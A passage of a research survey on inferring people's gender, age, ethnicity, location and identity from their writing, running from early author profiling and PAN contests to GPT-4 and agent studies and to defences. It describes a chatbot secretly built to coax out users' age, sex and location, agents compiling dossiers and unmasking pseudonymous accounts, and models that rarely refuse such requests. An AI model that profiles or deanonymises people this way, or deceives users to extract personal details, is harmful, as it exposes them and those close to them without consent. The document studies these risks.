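None of the defences for friend lists changes what a person has written, and someone with no visible friends may still have left years of posts. Researchers in author profiling were inferring gender from people's own words before anyone attacked a friend list. *Recent Trends in Digital Text Forensics and its Evaluation* (Gollub, Potthast and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 study in which Shlomo Argamon and colleagues identified writers' gender with about 80% accuracy in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. The study relied on parts of speech and on function words such as "the", "of" and "with", which reflect sentence structure much more than topic.

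### Age and gender in 71,000 blogs

In 2006 Jonathan Schler and colleagues turned to everyday writing and collected more than 71,000 blogs. Their classifier used features of style, including function words, parts of speech, hyperlinks and words missing from the dictionary. It also used content, in the form of the individual words with the highest information gain. Information gain measures how much uncertainty about an author's group disappears once one knows whether the author uses a certain word $w$:

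$$IG(w) = H - \left[\,p_w H_w + (1-p_w)\,H_{\bar w}\,\right].$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of authors who use the word, $H$ is the entropy of the groups among all authors, $H_w$ is the entropy among those who use the word, and $H_{\bar w}$ is the entropy among those who don't. Suppose half the authors are women, so $H$ is 1 bit. If 20% of authors use a word and 90% of those users are women, the word has a gain of about 0.13 bits. If only 1% of authors use a word and all of them are women, it has a gain of about 0.01 bits. The rarer word is better evidence about the few people who use it, but it gives almost no information about everyone else. Zheleva and Getoor's filter for Flickr groups used entropy alone, so it didn't favor common signals in this way.

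The classifier correctly identified the gender of about 80% of bloggers and the age group of about 75%. The public release of the data, Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, has 19,320 bloggers who stated their own age and gender, with an average of 7,250 words each. It has equal numbers of men and women, so the baseline for gender is 50%. For age, the baseline is about 43%, the share of the largest group, if the classifier's test data had a similar mix. The age task was also made easier by the gaps between the three groups, which were 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47, because the classifier never had to place someone aged 18 or 30.

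Argamon, Koppel and colleagues later reported in *Mining the Blogosphere* that the main difference between older and younger bloggers, and also between men and women, was how far their writing was outer-directed or inner-directed. If one trait of style varies with both age and gender, the two may be hard for a classifier to separate using that trait.

Accuracy also depends on how much someone has written. Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*, point out that the studies with 80% accuracy for gender used texts of at least 250 words. Another team reached 72.1% on blog fragments of about 15 words. A third team predicted age as a number for Dutch Twitter users, whose messages averaged fewer than ten words, and was wrong by 4.1 to 6.8 years on average.

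### The PAN contests

These studies used different data, so nobody could say which method was best. From 2013, an annual series of forensic text analysis contests called PAN gave every team the same task. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them on texts by authors the teams had never seen.

The 2013 data came from public social media and included 236,600 English-language authors for training and 25,440 for testing. The organisers used the blog study's three age groups, but limited each file to 1,000 words and kept authors who had written very little. According to PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), the contest also included documents by people who pretended to be minors, such as chat lines written by sexual predators.

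The results were far below those for blogs. Among 21 teams, the best score on English was 59.2% for gender, against a baseline of 50%. The best score for age was 65.7%, which the organisers compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But about 57% of the English test authors were in the oldest age group, so putting everybody there would have scored about 57%. Nine teams did worse than that.

Each figure in the table is the highest score that any team reached on English text that year, so the figures in a row may belong to different teams. The 2013 contest had three age groups, and the 2014 and 2016 contests had five.

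| Year and test text | Training text | Gender | Age group | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, social media | Same kind | 59.2% | 65.7% | 38.9% |
| 2014, social media | Same kind | 54.2% | 36.5% | 20.6% |
| 2014, Twitter | Same kind | 73.4% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 2016, social media | Twitter | 55.8% | 38.8% | 21.0% |
| 2016, blogs | Twitter | 75.6% | 59.0% | 39.7% |
| 2018, Twitter | Same kind | 82.2% | – | – |

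The 2018 contest covered only gender, with 100 tweets per author. PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) lists scores from 55.2% to 82.2% for English text, with several teams just above 80%. Another team reached 85.8% by also using ten of each author's images.

All of these programs had to learn from labelled authors, and labelling took a lot of work. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers did it. They searched for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a Twitter account, checked that one identifiable person ran the account, and usually worked out the person's age from the year they started a degree. They then took gender from the person's name and photograph. Two people did this independently and a third settled disagreements. After deletions, 428 English-language authors remained for training. In 2015 the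 organisers had instead asked Twitter users to report their own age and gender, but that gave them only 152.

Programs trained on labelled text of one kind do not always work on another. In the 2016 contest, teams trained on tweets and the organisers tested their programs on other kinds of text. On Spanish social media, the best score for age fell from 48.9% in 2014, when teams had trained on similar text, to 35.9%. Gender scores barely changed. Scores on English social media had little room to fall, since they were already close to chance in 2014. The Dutch test used students' reviews, and only five of 18 teams beat a random baseline of 53%.

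Blogs were the exception, as programs trained on tweets did better on them than the 2014 programs had, in both English and Spanish. The English test had only 78 authors, so each author counted for 1.3 percentage points, but the improvement appeared across most teams. A change of domain therefore doesn't always lower scores, but a team with no labels in the new domain can't tell whether it will. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) note in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* that every method before language models required labels from the domain in question. This requirement also limited which attributes researchers studied, and PAN mostly asked about age and gender because those were the labels it had.

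### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit profiles

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked in *Beyond Memorization* whether language models could infer personal attributes without being trained for the task. Most privacy research on these models had been about memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. Inference can expose anyone whose writing an attacker gives to the model, even if that writing was not in the training data.

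In their main example, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". The comment never names a city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre. Like the other examples Staab and colleagues published, the comment is not a real post but closely follows the content of real ones.

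For the actual test, they started with over a billion comments posted on the discussion site Reddit between 2012 and early 2016. They kept those from 381 subreddits, the site's separate forums, where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as forums about cities or for new mothers, nurses or students. They then drew 520 of the remaining users at random, with 5,814 comments in all.

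Staab and colleagues then labelled the profiles themselves, because they did not want to give personal data to contractors. They read each person's comments and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: sex, age, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income, but not ethnicity. For each label, they rated their certainty from 1 to 5 and noted how hard it had been to find. At the easiest level, the person had stated the fact outright. The middle level required some reasoning, such as estimating the age of someone who remembers finishing high school five years ago. At the hardest two levels, the labellers could use a search engine but not a language model.

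This produced 1,184 labels, and the study used the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3. The researchers gave nine models all of a person's comments at once and asked for step-by-step reasoning and three ranked guesses for each attribute. Unlike the human readers, the models did not see the subreddit names.

GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Larger models generally did better. The smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%. The table gives GPT-4's results for each attribute and the number of profiles labeled for it.

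| Attribute | Profiles with a label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

A single guess at someone's age counted as correct if it was within five years. The model chose from two options for sex and five for income, but had to name a location and an occupation in its own words. Staab and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 might have memorized the comments. They gave it the first part of 720 longer comments and asked it to continue them. Across all the models they could test this way, the only close matches were things like well-known jokes and web addresses.

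The cost matters at least as much as the accuracy. Two researchers had spent about 112 hours on the labels, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or four cents per person. Staab and colleagues summarise this as 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares total human hours with eight requests running in parallel, so the gap in working time is nearer 30 to 1. But an attacker could run many more than eight requests at once, and could hardly hire hundreds of careful readers. Staab and colleagues also found that standard anonymisation tools and the models' refusals did little to prevent these inferences.

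In a second experiment, Staab and colleagues built a chatbot that seemed friendly but was secretly designed to find out the user's age and sex and where they lived. After each message, it wrote private notes on what it knew and which question would reveal more. It then told a small story about itself and asked something harmless, such as what winters were like where the user lived.

Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so a second copy of GPT-4 played the users. It worked from 20 invented profiles and was told not to reveal the user's location, age or sex. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time overall, with 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. Naming the right city in most conversations is impressive, but the result for sex is much less so, because a random guess would be right about half the time. The experiment shows that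 such a chatbot is easy to build, but real people may be more guarded, or much less guarded, than GPT-4 playing a character.

### What the 85% measures

GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy covers only facts that a human reader had already inferred with reasonable confidence, so it is not the chance that GPT-4 can work out a given fact about a given Reddit user. With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible facts, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. GPT-4 matched the labels for about 911, or 22% of the total. Nobody could check its guesses about the unlabeled facts.

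The effect differs between sex and age. Readers could confidently infer the sex of 54% of the users but the age of only 23%. If GPT-4 did no better than a coin toss on the users whose sex the readers couldn't infer, it would have been right about the sex of roughly 76% of all 520 users. For age, it is confirmed to have been right about approximately 94 users, or 18%.

Many of the labels were also easy to find. In about a quarter of the 1,184 cases, the person had stated the fact outright, so the attribute was not hidden. In nearly half, the reader needed only a simple inference, for example from a mention of a wife. Only 89 labels were in the two hardest categories, which include examples like the hook turn. The overall figure is also weighted towards sex, the easiest attribute, which accounts for 26% of the labels. Weighting the eight attributes equally gives 81%.

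The labels may also be wrong, because they are readers' conclusions and no Reddit user confirmed them. Staab and colleagues had a second reader label about a quarter of the data, and the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 confident labels. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably cases where the readers were unsure. But readers and models could agree and still be wrong, especially if they rely on the same stereotypes. In one of the simulated conversations, the chatbot treated clearing snow from a driveway as a sign that the user was a man. The invented user was a man, but a human reader might have made the same guess about a woman.

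Because of these problems, GPT-4's 97.8% can't be compared with the percentages from friend graphs. LINK's 80.5% for gender on Pokec covered all the users in the test, including those with few or uninformative friends, and its guesses were checked against the users' own profiles. GPT-4's figure covered only people whose sex was already apparent to a reader. A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same people, using their friend lists and posts, and check the guesses against the genders they had stated themselves.

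Staab and colleagues ran one test with a known baseline and no such filter. They took 1,900 English-language authors from the training data of the 2018 PAN contest, half of them men and half women, and gave GPT-4 each person's 100 tweets. It identified the gender of 90.2% correctly, against 82.2% for the best contest program that used text alone. The contest programs were tested on different people, because Staab and colleagues did not have access to the contest's test set. Still, the leading programs were within about one point of each other, so a gain of eight points is large. For gender at least, this result is better evidence of what a language model can do than the 97.8%.

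### Invented users

Staab and colleagues did not publish their Reddit data because it consisted of real people's comments with personal details attached. The only similar public resource, PAN's, was hard to use because its organisers had often distributed links to tweets rather than the tweets themselves. By 2023 Twitter charged so much for access that Staab and colleagues could not reconstruct several of the older sets. They instead released 525 synthetic examples, each a single question and answer, which did not look much like a discussion forum.

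Yukhymenko and colleagues published the SynthPAI dataset in 2024 to try to fix this. They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each with values for the same eight attributes and a described writing style. Copies of the model then wrote comments as these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads. They chose which discussions to join, replied to one another, and were sometimes instructed to disagree. The comments were supposed to reflect each person's profile without stating it directly. The dataset has 7,823 comments that anybody can share.

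In a test with 40 participants, people could distinguish the simulated comments from real Reddit comments only 51.9% of the time. They took about four in five comments to be human, whether or not they were. When Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with 18 models, GPT-4 again came first, at 76%. It was right about sex 92.8% of the time and about age 69.4% of the time. Scores were around ten points lower than on the real profiles, partly by design, because real people often mention their age or city in passing and the simulated people were not supposed to. Models that had done well on the real profiles also did well on the simulated ones.

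The correct answers were also known for the simulated people. A human reader's conclusions about the simulated comments matched the profiles behind them 83% of the time, so even a careful reader was wrong about one time in six. Nobody could check the labels for the real Reddit users this way, and the standard for those labels was different, but this error rate is a reason not to treat them as facts.

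For the final dataset, Yukhymenko and colleagues kept only the labels that matched the profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400. This removed the errors, but also the cases in which someone's writing had misled the reader. The 76% is therefore another score on facts a human could infer, and SynthPAI can't show how often a model would be wrong about people who don't write as expected.

A more basic limit is that the test is circular. GPT-4 wrote the comments using its own associations with, say, a retired nurse in a particular city, and GPT-4 or a similar model then inferred personal traits from them. The shared associations should make those traits easier to infer. The consistent ranking of models suggests that SynthPAI is useful for comparing attacks or testing a defence, but it can't show how exposed real people are. The simulated people also have no lasting friendships, so the dataset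 can't be used to measure how much a friend list would reveal beyond what someone writes.

### Friends, labels and general knowledge

A classical author profiler can work much like LINK, learning a weight for each word instead of each friend from writers whose attribute is known, then adding up the weights in the same way. Word weights transfer better than friend weights, which are useless outside their own network, because words such as "husband" or "homework" suggest much the same thing on most sites. Even so, the 2016 contest showed that a profiler's weights could become much less useful when the kind of text changed.

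GPT-4 needed neither kind of training. Instead of a set of Reddit users with known ages, it had an enormous amount of training text, in which people it would never be asked about had explained what a hook turn is and who uses one. In another published example, someone from Switzerland mentions that "RS" was compulsory before university. The correct inference is that the writer is a man, because the abbreviation stands for military recruit school, which only men have to attend. A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled authors would probably not have seen the abbreviation often enough to learn this.

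Staab and colleagues measured this background knowledge directly, with no writing involved. They took census records of people who lived in New York but were born outside the United States, and asked GPT-4 to guess one fact about each person from a few others, such as their occupation, income and neighbourhood. They compared it with a conventional classifier trained on about 100,000 similar records. GPT-4 was given no examples, but it almost matched the classifier on place of birth, income and gender. It also clearly beat the baseline on race and education, but was further behind the classifier. The test on race is the closest the study comes to ethnicity, and it did not measure how well a model could infer ethnicity from posts.

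The hook turn and the recruit school have nothing to do with homophily. When a model infers that a writer who mentions a wife is probably a man, it relies on a tie between people who usually differ in gender, which is the opposite of homophily. The two kinds of attack therefore fail for different people. Friend lists can expose someone who has never written a word, while a language model that reads posts needs the person's own writing. Jurgens and colleagues' classifiers, which read the messages that others sent to a person, needed both ties and text.

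LINK and GPT-4 also depend on other people in different ways. If everyone in a friend graph hid their age, LINK would have no ages to learn from. Hiding everyone's age on Reddit would not change what GPT-4 infers from a comment about the moon landing. It relies instead on the people who wrote its training data, who can't withdraw what they wrote.

Author profiling is the direct predecessor of Staab and colleagues' work, which uses the same input and produces the same kind of output. The 2018 contest programs learned to distinguish men's writing from women's using 3,000 labelled authors. Five years later, GPT-4 did better on the same kind of tweets without being trained on any of those labels.

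## Language models that profile real accounts and the people around them, 2024 to 2026

Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Reddit users whose real ages and sexes nobody could confirm. Researchers have since tested newer models on the accounts of users whose personal details are better known, sometimes because the users supplied them. They have also given models the contacts, calendars and photos on people's phones, which contain information about many people besides the phone's owner.

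### Age, gender and ethnicity on real accounts

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested how well a model could infer the age, gender and race or ethnicity of 263 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the United States. They selected people whose posts about their own birthdays revealed their age, and withheld those posts from the model. They first showed OpenAI's GPT-5 the username and display name, then added the rest of the profile in steps. The model had to choose among six age bands, two genders and five racial or ethnic groups, or answer "unknown".

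The paper has no baseline, so the first row of the table uses its counts of users in each group. Always guessing the most common answer means guessing 25 to 34 for age, male for gender, white for race, and a Black man aged 25 to 34 for all three together.

| What the model saw | Age band | Gender | Race or ethnicity | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 24% | 56% | 34% | 6% |
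| Username and display name | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Plus the short biography | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| Plus one tweet | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| Plus two more tweets | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Plus the profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

GPT-5 inferred gender correctly from names alone in 94% of cases, so the rest of the profile could add little. Age was harder to infer. Adding a biography and one tweet reduced the average error from 10.0 to 7.1 years, and adding the picture reduced it to 5.5. With the picture, 90% of guesses fell in the right age band or the one next to it, compared with 60% for always guessing 25 to 34. Yang and colleagues switched to the older GPT-4o for the results with pictures because, they write, GPT-5 did not accept images through OpenAI's programming interface.

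The gender and race figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Labellers judged gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, and race mostly from how people looked in their selfies. The model was eventually given the same names and pictures. Yang and colleagues also replaced any user whose evidence was ambiguous. The 85% for race therefore measures how often the model agreed with people who had looked at the same photographs, and only for users whose race those people found easy to judge. Age is a fairer test because the labels came from birthday posts that the model never saw, and the model did worst on age. The paper also gives the number of hand-labelled profiles as 120 in one place and 263 in others.

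Asking people about their demographics gives better answers than inferring them. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) reused a 2018 survey in which people had reported their age, gender, social class and politics along with their Twitter usernames. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of the 1,384 accounts that were still active, and the models looked up the accounts on the web.

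GPT-4o identified gender correctly 78% of the time and o3 79%. Both are well above the baseline, since about 55% of the original survey sample were women, but well below the 94% that GPT-5 reached from names on profiles that Yang and colleagues had picked for being clear.

o3's 90% score for age is less impressive than it sounds, because the models chose among four age bands, one of which ran from 25 to 64. The median age in the survey was 33, so most participants must have been in that band, and GPT-4o's 72% may be no better than putting everybody there. The ages were also from 2018, so someone who was 22 then had moved into the 25 to 64 band by 2025.

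Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across six versions, o3's accuracy for gender ranged from 59% to 79% and GPT-4o's from 60% to 78%. The figures above come from a version that did well for both models. To find out which wording works, an attacker would need to test on some people whose attributes they already knew.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used much more text per person, with 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users. The correct answers came from the tags Reddit users can display beside their names, which some use to give their age and sex. Khan and colleagues kept only users whose tags stayed consistent, and removed comments in which someone stated either fact outright.

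When GPT-4o read a person's whole history at once, as in Staab and colleagues' experiments, it was right 92.1% of the time overall and 93.8% for sex, which implies about 90% for age. It failed on seven users whose histories were too long. Khan and colleagues' method, GraphProfiler, was right 88.5% of the time for sex and 80.8% for age. They report no baseline, and they counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age. That lenient standard makes their age results hard to compare with the 58% that Yang and colleagues report for fixed bands.

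In tests that checked models' guesses against users' own answers, the models identified gender correctly 78% to 94% of the time, and accuracy improved with more text. Only one test covers ethnicity, and its labels are weak. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so an attacker today could probably do better.

### Which posts give a person away

GraphProfiler's graph covers one person and does not use their friends. Its points are things that person has mentioned, such as a university course or a tight budget. Khan and colleagues built GraphProfiler to find out which posts make an inference possible.

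The program reads each post separately and builds a graph of the people, places and circumstances in it and how they relate to one another. It then groups closely connected points in the graph and summarises each group. To infer age, it retrieves the parts relevant to age, such as schooling and parenthood, and GPT-4o has to cite the records behind its guess, each of which links to its original post.

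The cited posts made up a median of 2.6% of a person's posts for age and 3.1% for sex, or about a dozen posts for someone with 450, the average in this data. Given only the cited posts, GPT-4o inferred the attribute correctly 51.9% of the time. Given the same number of randomly chosen posts by the same person, it was correct 7.5% of the time. Random guessing would do far better for sex, so the model presumably declined to answer in most of those cases.

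In one example, GraphProfiler inferred that an invented user from the SynthPAI dataset had a low income. The user never mentioned an income, but several posts touched on budgeting, part-time work and being a student. The inference stayed the same when Khan and colleagues deleted random posts, but changed to "medium" when they deleted the posts GraphProfiler had cited.

Deleting the posts that GraphProfiler cites does not protect most users. Khan and colleagues picked 30 of the real Reddit users for whom GraphProfiler had been right, deleted every cited post and ran it again from scratch. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% after they deleted the same number of random posts. Losing a random 3% of one's posts should hardly matter, so part of the drop from 100% must come from the method's own instability. The cited posts account for about 15 percentage points of it.

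The evidence is redundant, as it was among the friends in He and colleagues' 2006 experiment. Clues to someone's age are apparently spread over many posts, so deleting the most obvious ones leaves others.

### Names, stereotypes and the people they misdescribe

To see what models rely on, Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 X accounts for invented people, with tweets written by GPT-4o. X suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models still inferred gender and politics for the suspended accounts, about as accurately as for the working ones. A first name is reasonable evidence of gender but much weaker evidence of how someone votes.

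In the same experiment, a small web-browsing version of Meta's Llama 3 did not classify any account as female or recognise any conservative. A model from the French company Mistral answered most of the questions wrongly, and when the researchers asked it to explain a choice, it replied that it could not access individual Twitter accounts. The two GPT models were less accurate about the age and social class of women than of men. With only 27 accounts left, none of these differences is statistically reliable.

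Most of these biases disappeared on the 1,384 real accounts, which had years of posts behind them, but two remained. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates, and o3 identified men's gender more accurately than women's. Models seem to rely on the name and the face when an account contains little else, so people who seldom post get the most stereotyped guesses.

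Names work especially badly for ethnicity. From names alone, GPT-5 often confused Hispanic users with white users, and Asian users with the catch-all "Other" group. Yang and colleagues suggest that many people from immigrant families use English or culturally neutral names online. Macro-F1, which counts all five groups equally, was lower than plain accuracy at every step (0.59 against 0.69 for names, and 0.79 against 0.85 for the full profile), which suggests that the model did worse on the smaller groups. The data included only four Asian users over 65, too few to measure the model's accuracy for them.

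Their published example of GPT-5's reasoning shows how this happens. The model identified a user's first name as most common among white Americans and rated the evidence on race weak to moderate. Its instructions were to answer "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient, but it answered "White", with an overall confidence of 0.75. A Black or Hispanic woman with the same first name and an equally uninformative username would presumably get the same answer.

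This is the same baseline, applied within a group of people who share a name. Friend lists have the same weakness. A student whose friends mostly belong to another group looks like a member of that group, and a woman with hobbies that a model associates with men looks like a man.

### Friends and posts for the same people

None of these studies compares what a recent model infers from a person's posts with what can be inferred from the same person's friends, so it is still unclear how much a friend list adds.

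Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, had both the posts and the follower network of around 120,000 Twitter users, but predicted attributes from posts alone. They predicted occupation and interests rather than age, gender or ethnicity. They labelled 383 verified, active users by reading their profiles and tweets, then gave each model 50 tweets per person.

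Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, correctly identifying occupation 78% of the time with 18 broad categories and 62% with 38 narrower ones, and interests 76% of the time. It improved modestly on a 2019 language model, which reached 70% on the broad occupations after seeing a few examples. Meta's Llama 3.2 got 36% on the broad categories and under 3% on the narrow ones. Verified users are probably an easy group to profile because they tend to be public figures who advertise their work.

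Another of their tests did use the follower network. It measured whether a model could tell one user's posts from other people's. The model saw 20 older posts by a user, then had to pick out that user's newer posts from a mixture. On a score that combines precision and recall, GPT-4 averaged 94 out of 100 when the other posts came from random users, but 84 when they came from mutual followers, people who followed the user and whom the user followed back. Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 also did worse with mutual followers, though Llama 3.2 did better.

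Friends' posts are harder to tell apart, at least for the stronger models. Shared topics are a likely reason, because posts that Davoudi and colleagues chose for their similar topics were even harder to tell apart. This is homophily in text, and it implies that a friend's posts partly repeat the evidence in a person's own posts.

In Al Zamal and colleagues' 2012 results, friends' data predicted gender about as well as users' own data. A recent language model could make friends' data either less or more useful by comparison. It gets far more out of a person's own words than a 2012 classifier could, which leaves less for friends' data to add, but it could also read what friends write about the person, including birthday messages.

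Information about friends may not correct a language model's mistakes about gender. Bamman and colleagues found that people whose gender an older classifier got wrong from their writing tended to have more friends of the other gender. If the same is true of newer models, a friend list would help least with the people they misclassify.

### What a phone reveals about other people

Researchers have also used language models to analyze contact lists from phones. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 adults in the United States to run it on their own phones. The app requested access to the contact list, current location, calendar, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. Popular social media apps often request the same permissions.

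Two Llama models drew inferences about sensitive subjects from the data. For each contact, the input was the name, the area code and any organisation the owner had entered. A further step picked the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and the participant rated each one.

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, another 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 31% inaccurate to some degree. Radway and colleagues compare this with data brokers, who in an earlier study were right about gender and age 24.4% of the time. The comparison is unfair because the brokers had to answer set questions, while Priva-See could choose what to guess. Some of its guesses would also fit a large part of the population, such as owning a suburban home on a moderate to high income. There is no separate figure for age, gender or ethnicity.

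Many inferences were, or might have been, about someone other than the phone's owner. In overlapping categories, 23.9% of the inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", 9.6% a family member or relationship, and 2.2% a child. One participant confirmed an inference that they or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition, although the child had not installed anything.

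About 12% of the inaccuracies that participants described were true of someone else. For example, Priva-See inferred from photos of a person standing next to a horse that one participant had a connection to the horse, perhaps as its owner or a frequent rider. The person in the photos was the participant's daughter. An advertiser could use such an error just as well as a correct inference, since a parent probably buys a child's riding boots.

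The model also drew inferences from the contact list, much as earlier methods did from friend graphs. In one case it found that organisation names in the list included a term commonly used by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and concluded that the phone's owner was probably a member. This resembles the 2006 work of He and colleagues, except that none of the contacts had to disclose a religion on a profile, because the owner's own labels revealed it. Inferences whose stated reasoning mentioned contacts were accurate 53.9% of the time, slightly above average, although a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable guide to how it reached its answer.

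The model also guessed people's traits from where they lived. It inferred one participant's politics from how the neighbourhood votes, and possible involvement in the LGBTQ+ community from the neighbourhood's reputation for diversity. A third of the inaccuracies that participants described were wrong assumptions about income, and Radway and colleagues trace many of these to living in an area where the average income is high. Nearly 29% of the participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with about 8% of the US population, so this reasoning would fail for many of them. Wrong assumptions about age, race, gender and similar traits made up another 8.6% of the inaccuracies.

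The permission system requires consent only from the phone's owner. One participant objected to an inference about addiction recovery because it might expose people in their life who had not agreed to share that information. Garcia and colleagues had shown that uploaded address books could help locate people before they joined Twitter. Priva-See did not try to profile the people in the address book, and nobody has published a test of how well a language model could do so. A language model would have more data than Garcia's method did, since it could also read the calendar entries and photos in which those people appear.

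A company could go further than Radway and colleagues, who used open models without special training, limited the analysis to about three minutes so that participants would not give up, and looked at ten photos per phone.

### From attributes to identity

An attacker who can infer several attributes from an anonymous account may be able to work out who runs it, even though the attributes themselves do not name anybody. In a city of one million people there may be 7,000 women of a given age. If one in a thousand of them is a marine biologist, that leaves seven, and a mention of a former university or a second language could single out one of them.

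Simon Lermen and colleagues measured this matching step in 2026. At best, their system correctly matched 68% of people (recall), and 90% of the matches it proposed were right (precision). For every 100 people, it would propose about 76 matches, 8 of them wrong, and leave the other 24 unmatched. The friend-graph attacks had the same tradeoff between coverage and accuracy.

They also tried it on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the system correctly identified at least 9 of the 33 scientists it analysed. The redactions had removed names but left attributes such as the person's field, education and tools, which a language model compiled into a profile. An agent, meaning a model that can search the web and act over many steps, then looked for a real person who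 fitted the profile.

An attacker who knows the name of an account's owner may not need to infer anything, because the owner may give an age on a professional profile or appear in a photograph elsewhere. Most of the studies above measure how well a model can guess a fact from one account, so their results understate what an attacker could learn by first identifying the owner.

### Dossiers on volunteers

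An agent can also start from a known person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and location, using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents did as well as professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost, or about $16 against nearly $300 according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study.

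In a second experiment, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 people. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs to the end rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and the median reader estimated that the work would have taken a person 30 hours. Four in five found at least one item shocking.

Paleka and colleagues argue that cost used to protect most people, because investigating an ordinary person was never worth the money. Dossiers on a million people at $100 each would cost $100 million, which a government and some companies could afford. A jealous ex or an employer could afford $16 to have a few questions answered.

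Questions about a person's family and relationships also concern other people. The agents occasionally found hidden relatives and evidence of affairs. One volunteer had believed an affair was well hidden, but 爱范儿 reports that the agent put together the dates of a past and a present relationship and found that they overlapped. The volunteer had agreed to the investigation, but there is no sign that either partner had. Of the readers, 27% thought that their dossier contained something that could seriously harm them or people close to them.

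In this study the subjects judged the results themselves, which is better ground truth than any of the labelled datasets. But a score out of ten is a general impression and doesn't measure the share of claims that were true. The volunteers may also have more of their lives online than most people, or less to hide, and about 50 of them did not finish reading. The results provide little evidence about age, gender or ethnicity in particular, since an investigator who has found someone's relatives and home address will rarely need to guess them.

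## Defences for text compared with defences for friend lists, 2023 to 2026

Text should be easier to defend than a friend list, because people can rewrite their posts on their own, whereas a friendship also appears in the other person's list. But many of the clues that language models pick up, such as a mention of a hook turn, look harmless to the writer, who may not know what to change.

### Masking names and places

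Standard anonymisation tools find and mask items such as names, places and dates. In 2023 Staab and colleagues ran their collection of Reddit comments through one of these tools, Microsoft's Azure Language Service, before giving the comments to GPT-4. They set the tool to mask locations, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and references to people, including words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the commenters' locations fell from about 86% to about 55%.

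Masking worked best when the writer had stated the fact outright, reducing accuracy by 41.1 percentage points, to 43.9%. Accuracy fell by 19.0 points at the second of the five levels of difficulty and by 13.6 at the third, but by 31.6 at the fourth. Clues at the fourth level were often names that a reader would have to look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool masked them.

At the hardest level, accuracy fell only from 69.2% (9 of 13 guesses correct) to 61.5% (8 of 13). The decline over the first three levels is better evidence that masking fails when the clues are indirect. The test also left out sex, which the tool could not look for.

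Masking does no better in long documents. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* that one program masked 94% of the identifying words in 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights but protected only 33% of the personal facts in them. A language model could infer the rest from context.

### Relying on models to refuse

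A model could also refuse to infer attributes. In the 2023 tests, Google's models refused 10.7% of requests and Anthropic's 2.8%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused none. Google's figure probably overstates how often privacy was the reason, because many of the comments its models refused to analyse dealt with subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

Models of late 2026 still rarely refuse, even when the request is more intrusive. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text without searching the web. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. This works only for people whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Another Anthropic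 model, Opus 5.5, did not identify any account that had no earlier activity in the same forum.

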